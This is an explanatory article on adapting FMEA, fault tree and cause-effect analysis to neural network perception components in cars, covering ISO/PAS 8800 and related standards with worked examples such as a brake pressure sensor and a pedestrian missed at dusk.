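# FMEA, fault tree and cause-effect analysis of neural network components in road vehicles

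## The classical analyses and what a neural network changes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and cause-effect analysis are methods for working out how a technical system can fail, what would cause the failure and what harm could follow. An FMEA starts from the ways a part can fail and traces their consequences. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A cause-effect analysis follows a single chain between a root cause and the behaviour of the whole product, in either direction. Engineers do this work during design, when changes are still cheap. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American industry body, called FMEA the most commonly used risk analysis method in its field when it published a new handbook on the subject (AIAG, 2019).

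Engineers developed these methods for parts such as valves, relays and sensors. Many newer cars also use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules, to find pedestrians in camera images or choose a path through traffic. Such a program can run exactly as built, with no part broken, and still fail to detect a person in the road. Several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800:2024, now address this situation. A brake pressure sensor, which the classical methods can analyse unchanged, is the easiest starting point for seeing what the standards have to adapt.

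### One sensor, three analyses

In a car with hydraulic brakes, the pedal moves a piston in the master cylinder, which raises the pressure in the brake lines. A sensor measures that pressure and reports it to the control module that runs the antilock and stability functions. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) derived eight safety requirements for this sensor in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA. For example, its readings must be valid and correct, and must reach the module within a set time. A failure mode is the way an element fails to meet its requirements. They found two failure modes for the sensor and 19 potential faults that could cause them. They counted 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults across the braking system and neighbouring systems.

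An FMEA collects such findings in a table. Becker and colleagues give the steps, following the SAE standard J1739: list each function, identify its failure modes, describe the effects and rate their severity, find the causes and rate how often each will occur, note the controls that already prevent or detect the problem, and rate how likely those controls are to detect it. A complete row for the pressure sensor, with invented ratings, might look like this.

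| Function | Failure mode | Effect on the vehicle | Severity | Cause | Occurrence | Current control | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure brake pressure and report it to the control module | Reported pressure is lower than true pressure | Module adds too little braking support; car stops late | 9 | Corroded connector weakens the signal | 4 | Module compares the reading with the pedal position | 3 | 108 |

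Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the controls will probably miss the problem. The last column holds the risk priority number (RPN), which is the product of the three ratings, here 9 × 4 × 3 = 108. Teams traditionally worked through the rows with the highest RPNs first.

The product can give a minor fault the same score as a dangerous one. A flickering dashboard lamp with severity 3, occurrence 9 and detection 4 also scores 108, the same as a car that stops late. AIAG (2008) already advised against using the RPN as the primary measure of risk. The joint handbook that AIAG and the German carmakers' association VDA published in 2019 replaced it with an action priority, which the team looks up in a table for each combination of severity, occurrence and detection, and in which severity counts most. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the VDA's quality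 centre, VDA QMC, lists this among the main changes. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduces the same method. Plenty of published work on neural networks still reports RPNs, so a reader needs to know both methods.

A table of this kind takes failures one row at a time and handles combinations poorly. Fault trees exist for combinations. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what could immediately bring it about, then asks the same of each answer. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) compares the procedure to the reasoning of Sherlock Holmes, and mentions that just three trees gave analysts a complete overview of the Minuteman missile. Rausand (2005), in lecture slides on reliability, recommends that the top event state what happens, where and when. For the brake sensor, a small tree could read:

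- Top event: the control module uses a wrong pressure value during hard braking. This happens if either of the following does (OR gate):
  - A: a memory fault in the module corrupts a correct value.
  - A wrong value gets past the module's check, which takes both of the following (AND gate):
    - B: the comparison with the pedal position fails to catch the wrong value.
    - The sensor delivers a wrong value, for either of two reasons (OR gate):
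      - C: the sensing element drifts.
      - D: a corroded connector weakens the signal.

The lettered entries are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. In Boolean notation, with "+" for OR and "·" for AND, the top event is A + B·(C + D), which multiplies out to A + B·C + B·D. The three terms give the minimal cut sets {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The set {B, C, D} would also cause it, but is not minimal because B and C suffice without D. The single-member set {A} deserves attention first because no second safeguard prevents the top event if that memory fault occurs.

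All this is what *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* calls the qualitative result. The quantitative one needs a probability for every basic event. If the events under a gate are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An OR gate's output event has probability P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is roughly p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ when all the input probabilities are small.

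Suppose that over a year of driving the probabilities are 10⁻⁷ for A, 10⁻² for B, 10⁻⁴ for C and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for D (again invented values). The probability that the sensor delivers a wrong value is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴, the probability that it does so and the check misses it is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability of the top event is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

Events are independent if learning that one has occurred leaves the probability of the others unchanged. If instead severe cold made the sensing element drift and disabled the check each time, the cut set {B, C} would have the probability of C alone, 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, and the top event would be about thirty times as likely as the formula gives. Rausand therefore tells analysts to extend a tree down to basic events that are independent and for which they have failure data.

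Cause-effect analysis describes how one event leads to the next. For example, road salt corrodes a connector pin, which raises the resistance at the pin and lowers the signal voltage. The module then holds a value of 60 bar while the brake line is at 80 bar, so it adds too little support and the car stops late. Reliability engineers call successive points in such a chain a fault, an error and a failure. An investigator can also follow the chain backwards, from a complaint about long stopping distances to the recorded pressure values and then to the pin. She can test each link along the way. If she fits a new connector, for instance, the reading should recover.

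### How a perception network produces its output

A perception network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the pixel values of a camera image and outputs a list of objects, each typically with a box marking its position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

To train the network, developers collect driving images, and people mark the objects in them. The network computes boxes for a batch of images, and a formula called the loss function measures the difference between those boxes and the marked ones. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that difference, and makes the changes. After many repetitions, the developers measure the network's performance on images that they kept out of training. If they are satisfied, they fix the weights and install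 the network in the vehicle. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the whole process into eleven steps, from the request for data to the analysis of feedback after release.

In the car, further software discards objects whose confidence falls below a threshold and passes the rest to the functions that track them and plan the vehicle's motion. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the box around a pedestrian at dusk gets a score of 0.38, the software drops the box and the planner receives no data about the pedestrian, even though every operation ran correctly.

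Two standards cover these cases. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and assumes that the intended function is safe when it works correctly. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. A neural network can have both kinds of problem. A memory fault that alters a weight is a malfunction, and the methods used for the brake sensor apply to it with little change.

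The case of the pedestrian at dusk falls under ISO 21448, which has its own cause-effect chain (ISO, 2022). A triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of the driving scene, activates a functional insufficiency in an element. This produces an output insufficiency, which alone or together with those of other elements contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The chain has the same structure as the one that began with road salt, but no pin has broken, and a replacement network with the same weights would make the same mistake.

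### Four premises

The analyses of the brake sensor relied on four assumptions: that its function has been specified, that an analyst can list its failure modes, that each failure has a cause that an investigator can find, and that engineers can estimate failure rates and combine them. These assumptions are uncontroversial for a pressure sensor, but a trained network puts each of them in doubt, to different degrees.

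A neural network's task is harder to specify than a sensor's. A sensor has a pressure range, a tolerance and a response time, and any given reading is either within tolerance or outside it. With "detect pedestrians", it is unclear whether the requirement covers a figure on a poster at a bus stop, or a person of whom only a shoulder shows behind a van. The labelled images settle some of these cases by example, but others may have no answer. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so that the system cannot process it properly. Developers can instead set a statistical requirement, such as the share of pedestrians within 50 metres that the network must find. This is a testable specification, but it does not determine whether one particular missed pedestrian counts as a failure, and the second column of an FMEA must contain a particular way of failing.

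The list of failure modes was never complete even for hardware. According to NASA's handbook, analysts can realistically consider only a limited number of modes. In its example of two redundant amplifiers, experience shows that 90% of such an amplifier's failures are "open" and 5% are "short". Another 28 modes share the remaining 5%, and the analyst cautiously assumes that any of them would cause the system to fail. Because these modes account for so few failures, the assumption adds little to the estimated risk. For a neural network, unlisted modes might account for most failures, and the same assumption would then lead analysts to reject every design.

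Hardware is also easier to analyse because it can be divided into components with known functions. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, examined a vehicle camera component by component, from the lens to the image processor, and identified 26 kinds of failure, such as a broken lens, condensation and dead pixels. They then searched the literature for any they had overlooked. Designers do not assign a function to each layer of weights, so examining a neural network in the same way yields very little. Judged by its output, the network can miss an object, report one that is not there, or get an object's position or class wrong. These failure modes are easy to list but may be too broad to be useful, because a miss in fog and a miss involving a parked van can have different causes and require different remedies.

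In the brake sensor example, the investigator located the cause by replacing the connector and watching the reading recover. Schmitt and colleagues point out that trained models often operate as black boxes, so it is hard to see how they reached a decision. Millions of weights contribute to a missed pedestrian, and no single weight can be identified as the fault, as the corroded pin could. An analyst can look for conditions that correlate with errors, but *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In its model, weather affects both the luminance of objects and the performance of a camera-based detector. Bright scenes correlate with fewer missed objects, which suggests brightening the images before detection. Doing so raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, because high luminance by itself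 makes detection worse and the apparent benefit came from the weather. Shifting towards medium brightness, as the causal analysis recommends, lowers the rate to 5.39%. These differences are tiny and the example is constructed, but it offers some hope of locating causes in neural networks. It finds a cause by asking what would happen if a condition were changed, and that question makes sense for a network too.

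Hardware failure rates come from large populations of similar parts that wear out or break at random. A neural network does not wear out, and with fixed weights it will normally give the same answer for the same image. Its error rate therefore depends on how often the car encounters scenes that the network handles badly, so the rate changes when the car moves from a dry city to a foggy coast. A rate of misses per image also cannot be used directly as a rate of dangerous misses per hour of driving, because a pedestrian missed in one frame may be detected in the next.

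Ordinary practice seldom meets the ideal of complete failure data, so it would be unfair to hold neural networks to it. Becker and colleagues stopped their FMEA after the causes because they were analysing a concept without a specific design and had no data for occurrence or detection. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the reference data to assign credible risk ratings to camera failures, even though cameras are mass-produced physical parts. More field experience can supply the missing rates for such parts. It also helps with a network, but each retraining changes the weights, and it is an open question how much of the earlier experience still applies afterwards.

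Combining rates with the AND formula again requires the events to be independent. A fault tree for perception may use triggering conditions as its basic events, and Gansch and colleagues note that these are often related. For example, how much of an object is hidden from view depends on traffic density and the object's size. Two networks trained on the same images may also miss the same pedestrian, so multiplying their error rates can greatly underestimate the probability that both miss.

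## What ISO/PAS 8800 and related standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a production road vehicle that use AI. It is a voluntary publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. Its introduction assigns malfunctions of an AI system to an adapted ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to an extended ISO 21448. The document also applies to some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO sells the full text, and most public knowledge of individual clauses comes from engineers who have quoted or summarised them.

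### The chain from cause to hazard

Clause 6.7 contains the causal model behind the safety analysis. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes its first part: a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error that "can propagate through the AI system". The AI system consists of one or more AI models with their pre- and post-processing. The encompassing system is the larger vehicle system around it.

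The pedestrian at dusk fits this model. Dusk is the triggering condition, the network's poor performance on dim figures is the functional insufficiency, and the low confidence score is an AI error in one component. The error propagates when the confidence filter drops the box, so the AI system's output omits the pedestrian. If a safety requirement covers such pedestrians, the omission is an output insufficiency. The car may still brake in time if the encompassing system also has a radar that reports an obstacle.

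The chain also includes faults because a memory fault could produce the same low score, and an analyst who knows only that the pedestrian was not detected cannot yet tell which remedy will work.

Clause 6.7.2 sorts root causes into classes. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software vendor and a consultancy, Mickle and Nelson trace functional insufficiencies of an AI model to its data, its design or its requirements. For example, developers may have collected too few images at dusk, chosen training settings that favour average accuracy over rare scenes, or never specified that the network must find people in dark clothing. New images would close a gap in the data, but if the requirements leave out poorly lit pedestrians, developers have no reason to collect such images or test for them.

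The last part, 6.7.3, classifies errors by their impact on safety. A network makes many harmless errors, such as misplacing a distant pedestrian's bounding box by ten centimetres, and an FMEA with a row for each would be impractically long. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, reproduces a requirement that, during design, developers define sufficient measures against "contributing AI errors" and argue that the measures work.

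### What the developer has to analyse

During design, developers must analyse the outputs of the AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. Hawkins also reproduces this requirement. The analysis is meant to determine whether the AI system can meet the safety requirements allocated to it from the encompassing system.

The obligation to analyse outputs has no such qualification. It hardly needs one, because an analyst can examine the consequences of a wrong object list without knowing how the network computed it.

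The architectural elements are harder to analyse because the network's layers have no specified functions. Pre-processing and the confidence filter are ordinary software with specified functions, so an analyst can treat them much like the brake pressure sensor. ISO accepts, with the words "where reasonably practicable", that an analysis may sometimes stop at the network's boundary. *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), from the tool vendor Ansys, proposes this approach, adapting FMEA, fault trees and STPA while treating the AI component as a black box.

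Developers who use this concession and analyse only the outputs can establish that missing a pedestrian is dangerous, but the cause column of their FMEA stays largely empty. They then have to look for causes in the test results, the datasets and the training process. It may be possible to divide a network to some extent, and Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses how to identify software units within one. The requirement, as Hawkins gives it, contains no criterion for what is practicable. A developer with good tools for examining networks might have to analyse more of the network than one without them, or both might stop at the outputs and give their reasons.

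In the design phase, developers must also identify differences between the computing environment in which they built the network and the one in the car, and evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements. For example, engineers often store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the network runs faster on the vehicle's chip. If this moved a pedestrian's score from 0.52 to 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5, the filter would drop a box that it had passed in the laboratory.

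Clause 11.4.3 adds a safety analysis of the datasets. According to Hawkins, this analysis must identify potential dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and whether they could violate AI safety requirements.

Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system as a whole. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Subclauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require developers to identify the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the chain described in Clause 6.7. The clause also covers the scope of the analysis, analysis based on test results, and techniques. It includes a diagram of a top-down analysis, which suits a fault tree better than an FMEA.

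The part on test results departs furthest from classical practice. An engineer can predict most failure modes of a pressure sensor from its construction, but many weaknesses of a network appear only in testing. In an invented example, testers run a network on 10,000 images that each contain one pedestrian, and it misses 400 of the pedestrians. Of the 600 images taken at dusk, it misses the pedestrian in 120. The miss rate is 20% at dusk and about 3% otherwise, so the analyst has good grounds to add "misses pedestrians at dusk" to the FMEA.

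She does not yet know the cause, because pedestrians in the dusk images may also have worn darker clothes or stood further away. Such correlations can mislead, as the luminance example of Gansch and colleagues showed. She can also see the pattern only if someone recorded the time of day with each image. Otherwise, the 120 misses look like scattered errors in a network with an overall miss rate of 4%.

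### The techniques and how far ISO prescribes their use

Ansys lists FMEA, fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, STPA and Bayesian networks as examples of techniques in the scope of Clause 13. The list is not exhaustive, and developers may use the techniques as they are or adapt them.

| Technique | How it works | A question it could raise about the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Works forward from each way an element can fail | What does the car do if the output lacks a pedestrian? |
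| Fault tree | Works backward from one unwanted event | Which combinations of events leave the planner without data about the pedestrian? |
| Event tree | Works forward from one event, branching on whether each safeguard succeeds | After the miss, will the next frame, the radar or the driver prevent a collision? |
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Searches for deviations with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" | What if the output has no pedestrian, or one in the wrong position? |
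| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | Searches for unsafe control actions in a model of the control loop, without assuming that a part has failed | In which situations is it unsafe for the planner not to brake? |
| Bayesian network | Represents dependent variables as a graph with conditional probabilities | How much likelier is a miss if it is dusk and a van hides the pedestrian's legs? |

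ISO/PAS 8800 contains little guidance on how to use these analysis techniques. The subclause on them takes up about two of the document's 172 pages. One annex contains a worked example of STPA, but none contains one for FMEA or fault trees. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot set detailed process or product requirements because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. According to the official summary, the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods, such as deep neural networks.

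A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a row in the FMEA, how to rate occurrence and where a fault tree should end. Two companies could meet Clause 13 with analyses that have little in common. This freedom is reasonable while nobody knows which adaptations work best, because a fixed procedure might soon prove wrong. However, it makes it harder for a carmaker to compare the FMEAs of two suppliers.

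The strength of evidence needed to establish a cause is also debatable. Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA interpret the cause-and-effect chain strictly. They hold that developers must show what would happen if someone intervened on a condition, not just that the condition correlates with errors. They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and a guidance document called AMLAS, and used them to score six classes of methods for explaining a network's behaviour, giving two points for each criterion satisfied, one for each partly satisfied and none for each failed.

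A structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 on the four criteria for hazard identification, while the best method without a causal model scored 3. A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and equations for the size of each effect. SHAP, a popular method, ranks inputs by their contribution to a result but does not show causal links. In one case, a change in brightness had disturbed a driving model, and SHAP ranked it eighth.

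The scores concern the form of the evidence, not its accuracy, so an arrow in a diagram can meet Priyadershi and colleagues' criterion and still start from the wrong cause. They also applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, rain and darkness, to 1,996 real driving clips and fitted a causal model to the data. The model linked only three of the seven to changes in the planned path. A diagnostic method they trained to recognise the disturbance from its downstream effects was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer.

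They acknowledge that their strict reading is a choice and that other readings would favour no particular method. A looser reading seems more natural for the passages they quote, which require developers to identify errors, faults and insufficiencies but don't specify a standard of proof. Under that reading, an FMEA row with a well-argued cause would be admissible.

### Where the results go

Developers first use the results to refine the requirements on the AI system. Hawkins reports that each refined AI safety requirement must trace back to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, a triggering condition or a possible root cause of an insufficiency. Developers must also justify the refined requirements. For example, the FMEA row about dusk might lead to a requirement for more dusk images in the training set, and anyone who later wants to drop that requirement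 can look up the reason for it.

Numerical requirements alone are often inadequate for neural networks, because the range of possible inputs is too complex for anyone to compute an error probability. In an example from Mickle and Nelson, the probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Developers supplement this with a qualitative requirement to demonstrate sufficient diversity among the pedestrians.

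Some problems will remain after retraining. Developers must tell the team responsible for the encompassing system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space. Hawkins's stop sign detector, for instance, met its accuracy target only up to a simulated haze level of 0.5, so the vehicle team would need to know about that limit. For the pedestrian at dusk, that team could reduce the car's speed in poor light, add a second sensor, or remove dusk from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of road, weather, traffic and speed conditions for which the team designs the driving function.

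ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which ISO assigns to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. The effect and severity columns of an FMEA table describe the vehicle, so only the vehicle team can judge how much harm an error would do. Missing a pedestrian could be fatal if the network controls automatic braking, but matters much less if the network only highlights people on a display for an attentive driver. A supplier who knows nothing about the rest of the car cannot tell whether to rate the severity 10 or 3.

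### What the related standards add

ISO 21448 adds cause tree analysis, which is related to fault tree analysis. The tree's top event is hazardous behaviour, and its branches can end in functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions instead of broken parts. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Clause 7 of the standard requires developers to enumerate triggering conditions. The analyst can use that list to find possible end points for the branches. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) includes the forerunner of ISO 21448 among the standards that refer to STPA.

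Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 covers machine learning and its training. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the annex's title as "Implications for Machine Learning". ISO/PAS 8800 adopts concepts from this annex and extends them with guidance on safety requirements, safety analyses and evidence for machine learning.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance for all industries. It classifies AI by its use in a safety function and by how far existing standards can be used to demonstrate its safety. For Class I, applying an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is enough to do this. A network that detects pedestrians would be unlikely to qualify because of its functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework to road vehicles but does not explicitly use its classes.

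TR 5469 also applies FMEA to the training process, with each row describing a step in training the network instead of a part of the product. Analysts can do this even when the network is a black box, because people carry out the training steps and can say what each is for. Ansys also recommends a Process FMEA for the dataset analysis in Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. The specification was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 was published. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out vehicle-level hazard analysis, which a carmaker can carry out under ISO/TS 5083 or other documents.

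### The 2024 draft and the successors

A preview of the August 2024 draft is available online, and readers can easily confuse it with the edition ISO published that December. Clause 13 has the same headings in both, but the introductions differ on malfunctions. The draft refers only to Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, while the published edition refers to the whole series. This matters for safety analysis because the series includes Part 9, which contains the general provisions on safety analyses and dependent failures.

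ISO already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. It received a proposal for a standard numbered 8800-2 on 3 March 2026, and on 16 March it dropped an earlier plan to publish a second part as a publicly available specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. ISO intends to leave requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts, so any detailed instructions for an FMEA of a neural network are probably some years away.

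Worked examples may be published sooner, because in June 2026 the ISO working group on safety and AI began a technical report, planned as TR 25016, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

Mickle and Nelson expect ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace TR 5469. ISO and IEC registered the first two parts in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* (2024) will contain requirements and Part 2 (2024) guidance. A comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 (2026), which covers examples of application, ended in April 2026. The change from a technical report to a technical specification matters because, unlike a report, a specification can set requirements that a developer may claim to meet.

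## What counts as a failure mode of a neural network

Each row of an FMEA contains one failure mode, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to decide what counts as one when the element is a neural network. Engineers' lists of what can go wrong with a network include flipped bits in memory, missed pedestrians, a lack of robustness and poor labels in the training data. Some of these are failure modes and others are causes, and a team that mixes them up will struggle to rate its rows.

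### Mode, error, insufficiency, trigger and cause

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the whole chain from cause to effect. A car approaches a road sign that requires it to stop. The network that reads traffic signs does not recognise the sign because its training data contained no similar ones, so the car may drive on.

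| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The manner in which an element fails to deliver what is required of it | The network does not report a sign that requires stopping |
| Error | One particular deviation of the output from the correct output | The output for this image, at this junction, lacks the sign |
| Functional insufficiency | A shortcoming of specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour although nothing is broken | The network recognises only signs similar to those in its training data |
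| Triggering condition | A condition of the driving scene that turns the insufficiency into an error | A sign of unfamiliar design stands at the junction |
| Root cause | The origin of the insufficiency in the development of the network | The training set contained no similar signs |

A failure mode is a type of event, and an error is a single occurrence of it. If the network misses unfamiliar signs a thousand times, it has made a thousand errors, but the FMEA needs only one row for them. The insufficiency is a lasting property of the network and exists even while the car is parked. The triggering condition is part of the scene and need not be a defect, since an unfamiliar sign may be legal.

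Root causes are harder to pin down because a chain of causes has no natural beginning. For example, a training set may lack a road sign because nobody requested images of it, perhaps because the specification did not mention it. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) divides the reasons for a network's weaknesses into inherited ones, which follow from the principles of current AI technology, and acquired ones, which arise in specification, network design, training or post-processing. The paper treats the inherited reasons as given. An analyst can do the same and trace causes back only to the earliest point in development where someone could have acted differently.

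An error does not always cause harm. In the example of Abrecht and colleagues, the car still stops if the network mistakes the new sign for another that requires stopping. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes a car travelling at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to reach her, which leaves plenty of time to detect her later.

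Sämann and colleagues reserve the word "failure" for a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as unnecessary braking, and point out that many errors never lead to one. FMEA practice uses the word more broadly, for failures at every level. A "failure mode of the network" is therefore a way in which the network falls short of its own requirements, whether or not the driving system malfunctions as a result.

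The vocabulary may change again. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate sources of risk, but the scope of its planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, refers only to "AI errors".

### Four borderline cases

Suppose that a network detects a pedestrian in every frame of a camera sequence except the seventh. A tracker, which links detections from successive frames into a path for each object, fills in the missing position by extrapolating from the earlier ones. The network made an error in frame 7, but the tracker's output was correct throughout. Whether the network also exhibited a failure mode depends on its requirement. It did if it must detect every nearby pedestrian in every frame, but not if it may miss a pedestrian in one frame but not two in a row.

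Abrecht and colleagues mention such sporadic detections as a difficulty for trackers. The length of the gap matters because, at 20 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 0.7 metres during a one-frame gap and about 7 metres during a ten-frame gap. A useful entry would therefore be "loses a pedestrian for more frames than the tracker can bridge". Even a short gap can matter if the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, because the tracker has no earlier positions to extrapolate from.

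A correct box with too low a confidence score is harder to classify. In the example of the pedestrian at dusk, the filter dropped the box because it scored only 0.38. The filter worked as specified. Under the AIAG and VDA handbook, analysts should treat a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function, so the FMEA row would belong to the network. Sämann and colleagues count an unreliable confidence estimate as a separate type of error from a missed object.

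Nobody can tell from a single box whether its score of 0.38 was wrong. The network's scores are well calibrated if about 38% of the boxes that score 0.38 really contain an object. Suppose that testers collect 1,000 boxes from dusk images with scores close to 0.38. If 800 of them contain a pedestrian, the network is underconfident at dusk, and the failure mode belongs to the network. If 380 of them do, the scores are accurate, and the problem is a threshold that discards boxes with a 38% chance of containing a person. The row then belongs to the filter, because its specification is inadequate. According to Willers and colleagues, overconfidence is more common than underconfidence, and Abrecht and colleagues add that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data.

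In the third case, the people who labelled the training images left out wheelchair users, and the trained network does not report wheelchair users either. The network reproduces its labels, but its output is still an error because the labels were meant to convey the requirement to find all people. The failure mode is "misses wheelchair users", and the wrong labels are the root cause. If the same people labelled the test images, the test will count each miss as correct, so the FMEA should give the test a poor detection rating. Finding such labels is a separate task, part of tracing errors back to the training data.

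A class of object may also be missing from the requirements. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of an animal that the specification leaves out, so the training data contain no examples of it. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition, and the car may hit the animal. The network has not violated its written requirements, so there would be no failure mode under a literal reading of "fails to deliver what is required". ISO 21448 avoids this result by counting shortcomings of the specification as functional insufficiencies.

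The analyst therefore has to compare the network with what the vehicle needs, which the written requirements only partly cover. An FMEA built by negating each requirement in turn cannot contain a row for the animal that the requirements omit. An analysis that works backward from the collision is more likely to find it.

### From a stored bit to the vehicle

In all these cases, it mattered whether the analyst looked at the network, the filter, the tracker or the car. An analyst can choose from at least five such levels.

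| Level | Example of a failure mode | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | One bit differs from the bit that the manufacturer stored | The original file of weights |
| Neuron or layer | The computed value is wrong | Only the same computation in a fault-free copy |
| Output for one frame | The object list lacks a pedestrian | Requirement on detection |
| Object track | The track ends while the pedestrian is still in view | Requirement on tracking |
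| Vehicle | The car brakes too late | Safety requirement on the vehicle |

An event can be a failure mode in one FMEA and a cause or effect in another, depending on the level of the system being analysed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) treats the failure modes of a lower level as potential causes at the level above. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian and this interrupts the tracker's track, an FMEA of the network lists the missed pedestrian as a failure mode and the interrupted track as its effect. An FMEA of the tracker lists the interrupted track as the failure mode and the missed pedestrian as one of its causes. A team should state the level of analysis at the top of the table, or it may count one problem twice.

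Failure modes at the vehicle level are few and their consequences are clear, but one such as "brakes too late" could also result from a worn brake pad. The output for one frame is much easier to test, since developers can compare it with labelled images, but many of the errors they find will be harmless. Tracks are closer to what the planner uses, but they also depend on the tracker, so a good tracker can hide a deteriorating network.

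Unlike the other items in the table, a neuron has no requirement that it could fail to meet, because designers assign no functions to neurons or layers. This suggests that an FMEA cannot go below the level of the network's output. If a neuron in the middle of the network outputs 3.7 for an image of a pedestrian, an engineer has no document in which to check whether the value should have been 2.9. Willers and colleagues add that the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions also impedes fault tree analysis and common cause analysis.

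One reply is that a network has parts larger than neurons, and that these parts have interfaces. The driving network YOLOP, for example, has a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that combines them, and separate heads that output the objects, the drivable area and the lane lines. Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers software units within a network, takes this approach. In ISO 26262, a software unit is the smallest software component that engineers can test on its own. Annex F is informative, meaning it contains guidance but no requirements, and is only about three pages long.

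How well an analyst can identify the failure modes of a neural network's parts depends on what the designers have specified at each interface. Pre-processing must deliver an image of a certain size and brightness range. The lane-line head must mark the pixels that belong to a lane line, and people can check its output against the road. An analyst can therefore list ways for either part to deliver the wrong content.

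The backbone, however, passes the heads only a large block of numbers. The designers have specified the block's dimensions and perhaps its deadline, but not what the numbers should be for a given image. The analyst can therefore enter "no output", "late output" and "output with the wrong dimensions" for the backbone, each of which would affect all the heads at once, but she cannot enter "wrong features" because nobody has defined the right ones. The original argument thus holds for the content of the backbone's output but not for its timing or format. This helps only a little, since the pedestrian at dusk disappeared because of the content.

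Designers can address this by adding meaningful interfaces. Abrecht and colleagues mention perception models that expose additional outputs for sensor fusion or planning. If one of these outputs were the estimated distance of every pixel, developers could set a tolerance for it, and "underestimates distance" would become a legitimate failure mode inside what was previously a black box.

Analysts can also look for insufficiencies inside a network without assigning functions to its neurons. Sämann and colleagues describe heatmaps, which highlight the areas of an image that contributed most to a result. A heatmap may show that the network relies on only part of a pedestrian's body, which would explain why it misses people when a parked car hides that part. This reliance belongs in the cause column of the FMEA, and the failure mode is still the missed pedestrian.

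### Random hardware faults

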